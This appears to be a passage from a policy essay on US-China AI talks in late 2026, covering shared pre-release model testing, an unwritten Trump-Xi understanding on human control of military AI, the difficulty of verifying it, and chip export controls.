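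Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could matter for any later agreement because two governments that test for the same abilities in similar ways can more easily tell whether a limit has been crossed, as two companies could if they shared standards. However, exchanging methods does not require either side to apply them, and much of China's existing testing concerns the content of models' answers.

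Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to Xinhua, Xi called at the meeting for both countries to keep AI under human control.

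The understanding is less definite than Bessent's description suggests. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included it in a written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only an operation as a whole. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends that agreement to a wider and vaguer set of decisions.

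Compliance would also be hard to observe. A seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion, but nothing comparable can show a rival whether an officer reviewed a computer's recommendation or simply approved it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor the agreement. Each side also has an incentive to cheat, because waiting for human approval may slow its military down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does.

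The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in advance, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that officials had planned a second round of the dialogue for 27 November. Within ten weeks, the two governments had moved from a first conversation to a schedule, a channel and an unwritten understanding about military AI. In the terms used for companies, this is adoption on paper. It may lead to more, since governments usually talk before they limit anything, but none of it yet shows one state giving up an advantage because the other did.

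Trump's position makes such a step unlikely soon. Even as he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen two months later, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also said the country had to watch it and be careful. Like Reagan in 1985, he seems to prefer a race that the United States is leading over a halt on both sides.

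This refusal weakens Amodei's plan in two ways. American companies that want a common rule can't get it from a federal government that opposes slowing down, so each must decide alone how much ground to give up. And Chinese officials, who already distrust the companies' motives, have no reason to expect that Washington would hold its own developers to an agreement. Beijing would have had a harder time objecting that American companies were still expanding if American law had required them to slow down.

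The dispute over chips was also worsening. After allegations that companies had smuggled Nvidia's chips to China, the United States introduced controls that also stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced computing power abroad. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, the restrictions had reportedly slowed some Chinese models. On 4 December, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of abusing export controls.

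Slower Chinese progress may give American developers more room to be careful, which is part of Amodei's case for the chip controls. But the slowdown comes from the controls, not from a Chinese decision to hold back, so it is no evidence that restraint spreads. The controls also push Chinese developers to replace the chips they cannot buy. Alibaba said it was training its next flagship model on its own chips, and Bessent acknowledged that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy legally. As they come to depend less on American chips, Washington will have less to offer in exchange for verified limits.

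The dialogue also depends on the wider US-China relationship, because officials hold it within the trade talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.
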